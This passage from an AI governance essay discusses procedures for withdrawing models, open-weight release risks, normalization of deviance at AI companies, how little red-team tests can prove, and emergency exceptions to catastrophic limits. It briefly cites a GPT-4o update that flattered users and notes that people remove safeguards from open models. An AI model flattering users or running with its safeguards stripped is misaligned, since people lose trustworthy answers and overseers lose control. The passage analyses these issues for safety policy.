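Other companies could do the same with a hosted model if they had prepared. *Beyond Training* (2026) looks for documented procedures to slow, suspend or retire a model, and finds that four vendors offer them in part. OpenAI, for example, emails customers before it retires a model. Advance notice helps with a planned retirement, but if a supplier switches off a dangerous model without warning, an ambulance service that uses it to rate calls needs another way to rate them immediately.

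*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for tested incident plans that include a return to a version known to be safe. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, says that operators need a manual fallback and a way to preserve evidence while the service continues. The nurses' short script is useful only because they have practised it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular drills, and blame-free reviews so that the people closest to an incident will say what happened.

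Company plans lacked detail in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credited Anthropic with including incidents in its policy, but found that the company promised to develop procedures instead of describing existing ones. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so this criticism may be out of date.

A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released and which people download more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI found a dangerous fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could publish a warning and a better version, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards, and people have already trained thousands of open text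 models to operate without them.

A deviation for releasing weights therefore cannot be time-limited. An expiry date would have no effect, so the approver would be making a permanent decision and should ask for the evidence required for a permanent decision. A developer that wants a trial period can host the model first and release the weights later. A user that holds the weights, such as an ambulance service, can still have a time-limited deviation for its own use, because it can stop running its copy.

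### Whether AI companies are drifting

A company with good withdrawal plans could still get used to approving models that fall short. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's account of Challenger to AI companies. They describe four causes: pressure to release, treating past success as proof of safety, information that does not reach the people who decide, and oversight that loses its independence. They argue that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those processes.

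Barkett and colleagues' most practical proposal concerns staged releases, in which a model goes to a few users first and then to more. Each stage would require positive evidence of safety, and someone outside the chain of managers who want to ship would have the power to halt the release. If each stage instead went ahead unless someone proved a fault, critics would have to prove danger, as engineers had to on the night before the Challenger launch. For the GPT-4o update, the proposal would have meant asking for evidence that the model did not flatter people, and there was none.

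The argument is plausible, but the evidence that drift is happening is still weak, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. A company that loosens its safety policy may be drifting, or it may have learned that a rule was badly designed. They suggest comparing the dates of policy changes with other events. Changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while changes that follow competitors' releases would suggest drift. Nobody seems to have done this systematically yet, though it would take little work because the old versions of the policies are public.

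### Should some limits allow no exception?

The triage model could at worst cause a few deaths a day. Other AI systems could do far more damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. People disagree about whether a company should ever be able to get a deviation from a safety limit when the possible harm is catastrophic.

One argument against ever allowing it is that no test could support the request. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean test result should change anyone's mind. Suppose the question is whether a model gives harmful answers at some rate p or only at half that rate. To shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate, the number of independent prompts without a single harmful answer has to be about:

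n = 2.3 ÷ (0.5 × p)

The tester needs about 460 prompts if p is 1 in 100, and about 460,000 if p is 1 in 100,000. Kaur takes 100,000 as a feasible maximum. With that many prompts, a clean result for any harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000 cannot halve the odds. So tests are good at measuring common failures, like the triage model's, but poor at ruling out rare disasters.

The case for an exception usually depends on estimating a small probability. Suppose releasing a model a month early would save 500 lives through faster medical research, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, so release looks right. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000 lives and release looks wrong. Even if the model passes every test, the approver may not be able to tell which probability is correct. The approver would then be guessing, under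 pressure from people who want a particular answer, and nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

The best reply is that a developer may have evidence beyond tests with ordinary prompts, which are what Kaur's limit applies to. One attempt at a skilled attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts if the attack nearly always succeeds against a dangerous model and seldom against a safe one. A developer might also show that a model was never trained on the relevant material. This is a fair point, but evidence that strong should normally show that the model meets the limit or that the limit is wrong. If the model meets the limit, the developer needs no exception, and if the limit is wrong, the developer should openly ask for it to be changed for everyone.

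The main argument for allowing exceptions is that shutting down an AI system can be catastrophic too. Suppose a system is defending a country's power grid against an attack when engineers discover that it has crossed a limit on hacking ability. Switching it off might black out hospitals for weeks. People who write rules can't foresee everything, as the operators at Three Mile Island found when their licence prohibited a step they needed to take. A rule with no exceptions may also lead people to break it without recording that they did.

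Supporters of absolute limits can answer that this example is about a system already in use. A company that wants to release a new model can almost always wait, and waiting mostly delays the benefits instead of destroying them. Supporters can also argue that once an exception exists, companies will start to see every ambitious release as an emergency.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for suspending the release of any model that crosses a red line until someone has evaluated it again, but it also tells developers to weigh the added risk of open release against the added benefit. These provisions are consistent if the weighing applies only to models below the red line. If developers may also weigh the benefits of a model above it, suspension is strongly recommended but not required.

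American nuclear rules allow no enforcement discretion for exceeding a safety limit, but Section 50.54(x) gives operators an emergency power. The same division seems right for AI. A developer should not be able to get a deviation to train, release or expand a system that has crossed a catastrophic limit. If people already depend on the system, a narrow emergency power should allow it to keep running while stopping it would threaten comparable harm. A public authority, not the company, should declare the emergency, and the power should last only the hours or days needed to replace the system.
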